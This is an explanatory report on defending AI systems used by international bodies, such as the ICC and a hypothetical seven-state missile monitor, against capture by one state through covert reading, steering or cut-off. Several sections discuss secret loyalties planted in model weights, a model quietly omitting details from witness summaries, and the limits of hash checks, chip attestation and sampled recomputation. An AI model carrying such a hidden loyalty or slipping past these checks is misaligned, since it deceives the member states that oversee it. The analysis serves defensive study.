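# Multinational oversight of AI systems in international institutions as a defence against capture by one state

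## What capture by one state means for an AI system used by an international body

An international institution is a body that several states create to act for all of them, such as a court, an inspectorate or a United Nations agency. Many of these bodies now use AI systems to sort evidence, study satellite images or search documents, and they get much of the technology from companies in a single country. Capture happens when one state gains control of a system that should serve all the members. That state might secretly read what passes through the system, distort its results, or switch it off. Multinational oversight is meant to prevent this by having several states jointly check and control the system.

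Capture concerns the AI that an international institution uses in its own daily work, so the problem arises for a food agency as much as for a future AI regulator. Much of the writing on international institutions and AI has a different subject. *International AI Institutions*, for instance, reviews 49 proposals for new bodies that would govern the AI of companies and states.

International bodies already use a good deal of AI. UN bodies had 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 a year later, according to UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, now counts more than 785 activities across 55 UN entities (ITU 2026). Many are chatbots and translation tools, but some do work that governments care about. The UN Environment Programme's methane observatory uses satellite data and machine learning to track leaks. The World Food Programme's SKAI tool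 analyses satellite images to guide disaster response. The UN human rights office uses AI to gather open-source data on attacks against human rights defenders. All three appear in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). Outside the UN, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has Project Harmony, a platform that transcribes, translates and searches evidence and can compare faces (Just Security, *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*).

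Most AI applications at UN bodies are custom-built, but many use technology from American companies. In figures from August 2024, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination classed 325 of 363 applications as custom work. The underlying technology was listed for only 173 projects, fewer than half. Of these, 64 listed Microsoft's Azure cloud, 30 OpenAI, 30 Google and 20 Amazon Web Services.

### A monitoring body of seven states

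In a hypothetical case, seven neighbouring states sign a treaty that limits where each may station missiles, and they set up a small body to monitor it. The body buys satellite images from commercial firms and collects reports from its members and the press. It licenses an AI model to sort this material and flag suspected violations. Human analysts review the flags and pass the serious ones to a council of the seven states.

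Four members of the body could each have some control over its AI system. The first is the supplier state, whose law binds the company that provides the model, software, chips or hosting. The second is the host state, where the body or its computers are located. A third pays the largest share of the budget, and the chief data scientist is a citizen of the fourth.

Real cases can involve several states at once. An EU grant paid for much of the International Criminal Court's Project Harmony, Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped to build it, and the court sits in the Netherlands. A supplier's home state doesn't have to be a member either. The United States never joined the court, but the court has still lost some of its American technology.

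### Where a state can gain a hold

The monitoring body's model might learn from thousands of satellite pictures on which people have marked launchers, bunkers and ordinary lorries. Whoever supplies the pictures strongly influences what the model recognises. That is usually the company, which is subject to the supplier state's law, but the largest funder could gain the same influence by donating an archive. If the archive has many pictures of the neighbours' launchers and few of the donor's, the model will probably miss the donor's launchers more often than the neighbours', even if every label in the archive is correct.

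Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, and anyone with a usable copy can run it. Under an ordinary commercial licence, the company keeps the weights and the customer sends queries over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own computers, so once an international body has the file, the supplier cannot alter or withdraw that copy.

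The seven states can compare hashes to check that they all hold the same file. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes don't show that the original file was sound. Its weights may contain a hidden tendency to serve one actor, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call a secret loyalty.

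Hosting can give two states power over an AI system. The host state controls the building, the power supply and the police, while the supplier's home state can apply its laws to the company, possibly even abroad. A speaker at a French National Assembly hearing gave the example of the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which an American judge in a criminal investigation can demand data from service providers. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to require cloud and communications companies to hand over the communications of non-Americans abroad. That authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Avoiding American hosts takes some effort in Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70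 percent of the cloud market, according to a figure given at another National Assembly hearing.

Leaving a host is slow, too. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019 as a temporary, two-year arrangement, and it was still there six years later. *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, the report of a 2025 French Senate inquiry, found that a French alternative had appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer to set up. An international body in a hurry would also be tempted to choose the cheaper, faster option.

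After the members have examined a model, the company still sends new versions. An update can change which images the model flags, and a missing update can leave a security hole open. The supplier state may also decide who gets new models. American companies used to choose the first users of their strongest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July 2026 that the administration had begun to make that choice. A White House official disputed this, saying that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. A system administrator under pressure from their home state could also install a version that nobody else has seen.

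A state can limit what an AI system finds by restricting its inputs, without changing the model. In April 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. The company said that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Another provider, Vantor, said that the government had not contacted it. By Planet Labs' account, a request was enough to make it withhold the images. If the seven-state body bought its images from Planet Labs, its model would find nothing in that region even though it was working perfectly.

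The state under observation can also influence the system's inputs, even if it does not supply, host or pay for the system. Just Security warned that governments under investigation by the International Criminal Court might submit altered material, such as a photograph with one uniform digitally swapped for another. Small changes of this kind can lead a model to misclassify an image with high confidence.

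Finally, a state can exploit the system's outputs. A government that learns of a flag two days before the council meets can use that time to move its missiles. It might learn of the flag through the host state's network or from one of its citizens on the staff. More crudely, the largest funder can warn the director that an embarrassing report would mean a smaller budget next year.

### Covert reading, steering and cut-off

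These holds let a state capture the system in three ways. In covert reading, the state secretly sees the data or results that pass through the system. In steering, it changes the system's conclusions or actions to favour itself. In cut-off, it stops the system or withdraws what the system needs to run.

The best-known allegation of covert reading at an international body predates today's AI. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous African Union sources, reported that computers in the union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Chinese servers every night for five years. The Japan Times (2018) reported that China and the African Union both dismissed the story. Outsiders can't settle who was right, which is typical of covert reading because the victim loses nothing that it can see.

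Lawful access can be just as hard to notice. In 2025 Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France testified under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he added that this had never happened, and that Microsoft must ask US authorities for permission before telling a customer about a request. The US government therefore has this power over the data whether or not it has used it, and a customer may be unable to find out if it has.

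Steering is even harder to document, because a system that misses a launcher appears to have made an ordinary mistake. None of the cases above shows a state steering an institution's AI, but that is weak reassurance because a careful attempt would leave little evidence.

When a state cuts off access to an AI system, its users notice at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to end all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back the week before the controls ended on 30 June, as Bove reported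 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

A ban based on nationality is about the worst kind for an international secretariat, because most of its staff are foreigners whichever state supplies the model. The ban may also cover software that passes data to the model without a human user, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out. The monitoring body's image sorter would work this way.

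The forms of capture can also reinforce one another. A government could use the threat of cutting off a system to steer it, because a company whose product a government has switched off has a strong reason to accept changes. When the controls ended, the US commerce secretary wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The official worry was misuse by hackers, and nothing in Bove's account suggests that anyone biased the model's answers.

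A defence against one form of capture may do nothing against another, or may make it worse. If all seven states must approve every new version of the model, the supplier state can no longer introduce a biased update alone, but any member can use its veto to cut the body off from an update it badly needs. If *k* of the seven must agree to a change, any *k* states can pass it and any 8 − *k* can block it. One state can therefore block a change when *k* = 7, while passing or blocking one takes four states when *k* = 4.

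The effect of a refusal depends on what the vote is about. If only changes need consent, a refusal leaves the old version running, and the harm builds up slowly. If the system needs everyone's consent to keep running, one refusal stops it the same day.

Other defences have side effects of their own:

| Defence | Covert reading | Steering | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body runs an open-weight model on its own computers | Harder for the supplier state; the host state still has the building | No help against bias from training | Much harder for the supplier state; the host state can still cut the power |
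| The body adds a second supplier from another state | Easier, since two governments can now demand data | Differences between the two results may expose it | Much harder |
| All seven states receive the raw images and reports | Easier for outsiders, who have seven more places to break into | Members can redo the analysis | Members can carry on with their own copies |

### Companies and runaway systems

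An international body can lose control of an AI system because of the company that supplies it, without capture by a state. The company may raise its price, go bankrupt or forbid certain uses, and its wishes may be quite different from its government's. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic used its own influence when it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). In June the state used its influence through the export order, and the company objected publicly but shut down its top-tier models the same evening.

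A contract with a second company in the same country protects the monitoring body against the whims of the first company, but much less against that country's government, whose orders bind both. A company's policies can also unintentionally create an opening for a state. For example, Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get round its safeguards, and a government can ask for that data while the company holds it.

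Capture is a different danger from an AI system escaping everyone's control. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on loss of control in September 2026, which UNRIC, a UN information centre, lists among its sources. No state gains from a loss of control, and all seven members have the same interest in stopping the system, but one of them may be responsible for a capture. Making AI obedient doesn't remove the risk of capture. Davidson and colleagues, who write about coups within a country, argue that developers who can align an AI system to a chosen goal could also align it to one person or a small group. The same would seem to hold for a government.

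### Verification, audit and shared control

Verification, one of three kinds of multinational defence, means checking facts about the system that the body is actually using. The seven states might compare the hash of the running model with the hash of the version they approved, or ask for an attestation, which is a chip's signed record of the software and model it is running. They can also check findings by analysing the raw images separately.

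An audit examines how the model behaves and how it came to behave that way. Auditors from several of the seven states could show the model matched pictures of the same launcher on different members' territory and count how often it misses the launcher. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors looking for secret loyalties study the training data and training code as well as the model. A black-box audit, in which auditors see only inputs and outputs, is easier to arrange but can miss more.

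Shared control prevents any one state from acting alone. The members might divide a cryptographic key so that installing a new version requires several of them, or they might jointly own the computers and appoint the administrators. Shared control can stop some kinds of interference before they happen, whereas verification and audit mostly reveal problems.

Verification, audits and shared control each have gaps that the others partly fill. Verification won't catch a biased model if that is the model the council approved. Somebody may replace a version a week after it passes an audit. Under shared control, seven states can still approve an update that none of them understands. If the supplier state forbids its company to deliver the model at all, the seven states may have no model to verify, audit or control.

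## When a supplier's government cuts an institution off

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it uses American technology to handle much of its evidence. Since February 2025 the US government has sanctioned the court's prosecutor, then many of its judges, and then the court itself. The case shows how a cut-off unfolds and which defences still work once it has begun.

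### What the prosecutor's office built

The prosecutor's office began Project Harmony in 2022 to move its digital evidence onto modern software. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), published by the news site Justice Info, describes the project's main parts. OTPLink, a web portal opened in May 2023, lets witnesses, campaign groups and governments submit information about possible crimes. It uses machine learning to help staff process the submissions faster. eVault, a cloud service from a Boston company, has stored the office's electronic evidence since August 2023. RelativityOne, from the Chicago company Relativity, is cloud software for searching and analysing evidence. The court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity in 2022.

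Among the project's builders, Microsoft and Avanade are also American, and only Accenture, in Dublin, has its headquarters outside the United States. A witness's video might arrive through OTPLink, be stored in eVault and reach a lawyer through RelativityOne. A US government order to one company in Boston and another in Chicago would stop the video before it reached the lawyer.

Nobody at the court seems to have weighed this risk at the time. Herman von Hebel, who became registrar (the court's chief administrator) in 2013, told Justice Info that the nationality of suppliers was not yet a topic. People argued about how to replace paper and whether the prosecutor should have separate systems. The member states held the budget at zero growth, which von Hebel thought was bad for IT security. One source remembered a 2018 overview in which three of the court's top five software products came from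 Microsoft.

### From one email account to the whole court

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorises sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court. The first target was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans and American companies may not provide a sanctioned person with services, including technology. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both.

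In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped its services to the court. In a fuller account, Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected after contact between the company and the court, but maintained that it had never suspended service to the court as a whole. Both statements can be true, but they do not establish whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. The sanctions were presumably the reason either way.

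The US government sanctioned four judges in June, both deputy prosecutors and two judges in August, and two more judges in December. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, gave some companies and people who dealt with the judges sanctioned in June about a month to end those dealings, under a licence that expired on 8 July.

Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that work in the prosecutor's office slowed for the first few months while staff tried to determine what might violate the sanctions. Reuters reported that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to leave. There was also a risk that nervous companies would overcomply by cancelling more than the sanctions required. Even so, Thorne said, investigations continued and American technology companies kept working with the court.

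On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk on about 1,800 workstations. openDesk is an open-source office package from ZenDiS, a state-owned company that Germany's interior ministry founded in 2022. ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September 2026. The two dates are almost eleven months apart, about ten times the notice in the June 2025 licence, though the court may have completed the change somewhat earlier.

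openDesk, an office package for email, documents and calendars, replaced the court's most visible American product. It cannot search a large archive of evidence or compare faces, so it did not replace the analysis tools of Project Harmony. The court also prepared by paying its staff months in advance. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan, who is herself under sanctions, spoke of a "buffer" that included emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking.

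That same September a Dutch hosting firm withdrew its services, weeks before the United States sanctioned the court as an institution. A European company can have American owners, customers, lenders or software licences, and any of these is a reason to drop a client that the United States is about to sanction. In December 2025 Dutch ministers had already told parliament that they were talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance with sanctions.

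### What the licences allow

On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury added the whole court to its main sanctions list. This freezes all the court's property in the United States, or in the possession of Americans anywhere, unless a licence or exception applies, as the post *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions explains. The freeze might cover evidence files on an American company's servers, if those count as property.

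Press reports differ on how the US sanctions affected the International Criminal Court's computers. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) says the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave businesses six months to end their ties with it. *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026) instead mentions an exemption for information technology, separate from a 180-day licence for keeping the court running.

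The Treasury's notice supports Xinhua's version. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) lists four general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone may use without applying. General License 13 covers "certain transactions" with the court. General License 14 separately covers "certain transactions related to telecommunications and enterprise software". The other two cover pensions and some of the court's detainees.

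The law firm Steptoe summarised the licences in Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). General License 13 lets people maintain or wind down their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027, 180 days after the listing. It covers salaries, insurance, utilities and member states' contributions. General License 14 allows telecommunications, internet communications, cloud services and support for enterprise software, and Steptoe gives no end date for it. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that it has none, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state agency, and Russia has its own quarrel with the court, but this account is consistent with Steptoe's. The six-month deadline therefore seems to apply to the court's other business but not to its cloud and software suppliers.

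The court still depends on Washington's permission. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that the exemption did not mean a softer position and that the restrictions could tighten again. The licence allows American companies to serve the court but doesn't require them to, and any of them may decide the business isn't worth the legal risk.

The April deadline can also hurt the court's computer systems indirectly. Unless the Treasury extends General License 13, the court could keep lawful access to its American software but lose much of what it needs to use it, including the ability to pay its analysts and its electricity supplier.

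### The American reasons and the court's reply

The US government's main complaint is about jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), but the court investigated events in Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump would never let the court prosecute Americans. He added, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

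The International Criminal Court answers that its jurisdiction depends on where a crime took place, so it can try anyone who commits a war crime on a member's territory, whatever their nationality. It called the US sanctions an assault on the rule of law and said it would continue its work. Three of its judges were already suing the US government over being sanctioned and over the executive order that authorized it, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

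The 180 days were meant to give the court's members time to show progress in meeting American concerns, according to Xinhua's report on a State Department fact sheet. So the deadline puts pressure on governments that can change the court's rules and budget.

### Why votes and audits could not keep the services running

Suppose that in 2024 the court's members had set up a joint committee to oversee Project Harmony, with a vote on every software update and auditors from a dozen countries. The auditors might have found that the face-matching tool made more errors with some groups of people than with others, and the committee could have had this corrected. None of this would have made a difference to the American suppliers on 9 October 2026. Their problem was the risk of prosecution in the United States, not a software fault that auditors could find, and a unanimous vote in The Hague would not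 have protected a manager in Chicago from that risk. The committee also couldn't have put pressure on the United States by threatening to take away its vote, because the United States isn't a member of the court.

Members' votes could have helped earlier, when money and time were available. The Assembly of States Parties, where the members meet, could have paid for a second system or refused any contract without a tested way out, but it kept the budget flat. Once the sanctions came, the court had to rely on what it already had, such as copies of the evidence, software it could legally run, computers, and staff who knew how to use them.

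The amount of notice also varies widely. The court's general licence gave 180 days, the licence of June 2025 gave about a month, and Anthropic switched off its top models on the evening of the US order. If moving a system takes eleven months and the institution gets six months' notice, it needs either to be able to run the system without the supplier for five months or to have started the move five months before the notice.

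### Self-hosting and the host state

An institution that hosts its own system buys the computers, keeps them on its own premises and employs the people who run them. No outside operator can lock its accounts, and a foreign court cannot obtain its files by serving an order on a cloud company. To host an AI system, the institution also needs a copy of the model's weights and a licence to use them. If it owns the servers but sends each query to a company's model over the internet, it gains very little of this protection.

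If the supplier state forbids all sales, a self-hosted system declines slowly instead of stopping suddenly. The machines keep running, but security updates may end and broken parts become hard to replace. American companies design most of the specialised chips that run large AI models, so even a European model on European premises usually needs American hardware. A small institution that self-hosts also gives up the large security teams of a cloud company. This is a real drawback, since the court reported serious cyberattacks in both 2023 and 2025.

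Self-hosting also cannot replace lost evidence. Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal* found that at least twenty human rights organisations that had given the court evidence or expert help have ended or drastically reduced their cooperation since 2025 because of the sanctions. Even if OTPLink ran perfectly on the court's own machines, it could still receive fewer submissions.

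The more equipment an institution keeps in one building, the more it depends on the host state. A host-state agreement is a treaty that limits what that state may do. The Netherlands, for example, has agreed that the court's premises and archives are inviolable, so Dutch police may not simply enter and take a server. Such an agreement can also require the host to help with electricity and other public services.

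But the treaty binds only the host country. It could not stop the United States from imposing sanctions, and it did not keep the Dutch hosting firm as a supplier. Protection for the court's own building may also help little if its data is stored in a rented data hall elsewhere in the city. An agreement should therefore list every site and specify who must restore power or network access, and how quickly.

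A backup in another state reduces an institution's dependence on one host. Estonia backs up government data in Luxembourg, where a 2017 treaty gives its servers protection similar to an embassy's. An international institution could sign a similar treaty with one of its members, but it would then have two sites to protect from intelligence services.

### Suppliers in several states

An institution with suppliers in two states can continue with one if the other's government cuts it off. If each government has a 5 percent chance of ordering a cut-off in any given year, and they decide independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The risk of losing all service is then a twentieth of what it would be with one supplier.

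The risk of covert reading rises, however, if both suppliers hold the full data. Suppose each government also has a 5 percent chance of secretly demanding the files. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, nearly twice the risk with one supplier. The institution can limit this risk by giving the standby supplier only encrypted files and keeping the key, but the standby then cannot analyse the files until the institution unlocks them.

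The assumption that governments decide independently is also doubtful. According to Lee, Rubio said that the United States expected its allies to join the action against the court. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five EU countries instead said they strongly disagreed. A supplier in one of those countries would therefore have been a good second choice in October 2026, at least in principle. But the Dutch hosting firm's withdrawal shows that a company may not follow its government.

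Two suppliers from different countries can also both depend on a third country. A French and a Canadian company may both rent computers from Amazon, or build their products on the same American model. The institution has to ask about subcontractors, chips, payment services and software licences as well as where each supplier is based.

A second contract helps only if the institution can switch to it. The seven-state monitoring body, for instance, would need its own copy of every satellite picture and every label its analysts have added, in a format that both systems can read. It would also need to run the standby system regularly on real work. Otherwise the staff may discover only after a cutoff that the standby misses half the launchers. Paying for two systems and learning both is a heavy burden for a small secretariat, so it may make sense to duplicate only the tasks that cannot wait.

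### The EU blocking statute

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions laws on its list, so the EU would first have to add the American measures against the court. It could do so well within the 180 days. In June 2018 the European Commission adopted an update covering renewed US sanctions on Iran, and it took effect that August.

Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen has called the statute the "nuclear option". Quell reported that by the time of the listing, the Netherlands had been discussing with the Commission how to use it quickly if necessary. The campaign group DAWN (2026) wanted the EU to act at once, because European banks were moving closer to dropping the court as a client out of fear of Washington.

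The statute is meant to deter overcompliance. A Dutch hosting company or a German bank that wants to drop an institution as a customer because of American sanctions would face a European law against doing so, and could cite that law when American officials complain. The statute covers companies established in the EU, including subsidiaries of American groups. But a subsidiary in Dublin may be unable to keep a cloud service running if its American parent has to withhold the software.

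In practice the protection has limits. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank Bank Melli in 2018, after the bank came under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the US sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court added that a national court must consider whether continuing the contract would cost the company disproportionately. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The companies best able to host a large institution's systems often have big American businesses, so they would have the strongest case for an exception.

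A lawsuit of this kind can also take years. The court could eventually win damages or get its contract restored under the statute, but that would not keep its servers running in the first week of a cutoff.

### Escrow of weights and code

In an escrow contract, the supplier deposits a copy of its product with a neutral agent, who gives it to the buyer if a specified event occurs. Software buyers have long used escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. A deposit for an AI system would have to contain the weights, the program that runs them, the settings and the supplier's instructions for the model. It would also need test questions with the system's usual answers. The institution should ask for a trial release, in which the agent installs everything on computers with no connection to the supplier and repeats the test. If a file is missing, the supplier can still provide it.

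The contract has to list government orders among the events that release the copy. A clause that covers only bankruptcy doesn't help when a solvent supplier's government forbids it to continue. The agent's location matters just as much, because an American agent holding an American company's weights must obey an American order. Under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable, for instance, an agent in the United States could hardly have released that model to a foreign institution.

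The deposited model weights should therefore be in another state before trouble starts, with written permission to use them. Few leading AI companies would readily agree to this. The weights are among their most valuable possessions, a thief needs only one copy, and their own government may object to sending them abroad. The members could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among themselves, but the company would still give up exclusive control.

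Escrow is more realistic for a small specialised model, such as one that recognises missile launchers. The supplier risks less, and the institution can run the model on modest hardware. Even then, escrow only preserves access to the deposited version. If the supplier updates its product every month but deposits it once a year, the institution may have to return to a model that is eleven months old and was not trained to recognise the newest launcher.

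### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model gives an institution much of the protection that escrow is meant to provide, without an agent or a release clause. The institution downloads the file while it is freely available, tests it, and stores copies in several places. Many open-weight licences also allow users to adapt the model, so the monitoring body could train it further on its own marked pictures. It would still need computers and skilled staff, and would have to arrange its own support.

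The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. They are some months behind the best closed American models, but that gap is unlikely to matter much for translation, document search or sorting images. They are an obvious fallback for a court under American sanctions, but using them would replace one powerful supplier state with another.

The new dependence is on future releases. If the model runs on a computer in The Hague with no outside connection, the developer can neither switch it off nor receive data from it. But a Chinese company may stop publishing its best weights, either by choice or because its government tells it to. The institution would then be left with the old model while others moved to newer ones, and it would have fewer alternatives if it had dropped its other suppliers.

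Steering is the greater worry. Chinese rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained with those rules in mind may give evasive answers about subjects that are sensitive in China. A secret loyalty could be more specific. For example, a model summarising witness statements about a Chinese security operation might leave out a few details. Outsiders can study open weights as closely as they like, but nobody can yet certify that a model, whether Chinese or American, has no such tendency.

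Members may also disagree about which country they mistrust. An institution whose members include both American and Chinese allies might find that no strong model is acceptable to everybody. It could then choose models by task. A Chinese model might translate files on a conflict in which China has no stake, while a weaker model from a third state sorts the evidence in cases that concern China. For the monitoring body, a small image model that the members trained themselves may be good enough, and its staff could compare the results with those of the stronger foreign model on the same pictures.

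## Checking that the running system is the one the members approved

Suppose the seven states of the monitoring body have approved a model that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures, and it now runs on the body's own computers. A month later, one member suspects that somebody has replaced it. The members can compare the files on the machine with those they approved, use its chips to produce a signed record of what they are running, repeat some of the model's work on other computers, and inspect the machine room. All of these checks require the members to trust somebody, and they will find it hardest to avoid trusting the chip maker and, with it, the supplier state.

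Most research on such checks concerns treaties on AI development, in which rival powers want to know what happens in each other's data centres. The members of the monitoring body have a smaller and in some ways different problem, since they want to know what happens in their own.

### Recording the approved version

Each state computes the hash of the approved weights on its own computer and compares the result with the others', so none has to rely on another's equipment. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash under a modern hash function, so the members can also use the hash to recognise the approved file later.

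The weights are only part of the system. The model might give each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the program might flag every picture that scores above 0.5. If someone raises that limit to 0.8, the system will miss launchers even though the weights are unchanged. The members therefore also need hashes of the program, the settings and any written instructions to the model. They should build the program themselves from its source code, which they can read to see what it does. Every approved update needs a dated entry, so that members can check a flag from March against the version that ran in March.

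Members can easily hash an open-weight model themselves. If a company keeps its weights secret, it can compute the hash for them, but they must then trust that it hashed the model they tested. The company could instead bring the weights to a guarded room, let the members' computers hash them there, and wipe those computers before anyone takes them away.

### The chip's signed statement

Finding the right file on a disk does not prove that the computer is running it. To prove that, the members need an attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, which the owner should be unable to extract. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the approved program then hashes the weights as it loads them. A member state sends the machine a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes and sends back the result. The state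 checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hashes with its own record. Because the number is new, the state can tell that the reply is not a copy of an earlier one.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the internet standard for attestation distinguishes an attester, a verifier and a relying party. In the monitoring body, the chip is the attester, the technicians who check its signature are the verifier, and the council that acts on the result is the relying party. Each of the seven states can run its own verifier and query the chip at any time, so none has to trust a central office. But all seven verifiers depend on certificates from one manufacturer.

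An attestation helps protect members against a system administrator who installs another model overnight or a host state that gets into the building, but it does much less against the state that supplies the chip. If the manufacturer misuses its keys or hides a flaw in the design, perhaps on its government's orders, a false attestation may look just like a true one. Most of these chips are American designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. An American chip's signature would therefore do little to reassure seven states that worry about American influence.

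Even an honest manufacturer may sell a chip that a capable state can break. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the record of chip security features mixed at best. It cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions, and a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and customers reward speed more than security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects that some states could defeat confidential computing, the chip feature that keeps data hidden from a machine's owner and supports attestation.

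An institution that rents a model over the internet may be unable to get an attestation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines, but none of the four offered attestation through its ordinary model service. Ansari estimates that adding it would take two to three years, and attributes its absence more to the companies' product decisions than to missing technology. An institution that owns recent Nvidia chips can already use attestation. It should keep its own copies of the certificates and the checking software, because the check might otherwise stop working if the supplier cut off its services.

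### Recomputing a share of the outputs

The members can rely less on the chip if they test its results. For every picture, the system stores a record of the input, the hash of the model version, any random numbers it used and the score. It immediately sends a hash of that record to all seven states, so nobody can change the record later without the states noticing. The states draw some records at random and run the approved model on the same pictures, using computers they trust. They should make the draw after the hashes arrive, and each should contribute to the random numbers that decide it, so that no state can predict or control which records are chosen.

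Suppose someone has altered *m* outputs, and the members recompute a random share *s* of all outputs. They miss each altered output with probability 1 − *s* and miss all of them with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ, so they notice at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ. If they recompute 1 percent of outputs, they have about a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one alteration when there are 300, but only about a 10 percent chance when there are 10.

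| Share recomputed | 1 altered output | 10 altered | 100 altered | 300 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures hold only if recomputation always exposes an alteration. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, *s* becomes 0.8*s* in the calculation, and the members' chance of noticing at least one of 300 alterations at a 1 percent share falls from 95 to 91 percent.

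Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks will detect misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent probability, however many records there are. Researchers on AI treaties find this encouraging because they worry about violations on a huge scale. But if the monitoring body handles 2,000 pictures a day, 0.1 percent is about 730 pictures a year, and a state that wants to hide one missile battery may need to alter only five.

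Random sampling is therefore a weak defence for an institution whose individual findings matter. A small institution can recompute much of its output. A second machine of the same size could redo the work on all 2,000 daily pictures. A court with much more material might recompute everything that reaches a judge and 1 percent of the rest. Members could also ask for particular pictures to be recomputed, though a state that does so may reveal what its own spies have told it.

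The approved system can give different answers to the same input even if nobody has tampered with it. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) traces much of the variation in language models to this effect. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that, in one experiment, a large language model given the same input 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off produced 80 different outputs.

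The members can remove the variation between repeated runs or allow for it. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models, now have settings that make repeated runs identical. Karvonen and colleagues caution that exact repetition needs the same chip and software in both runs. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding differences between machines.

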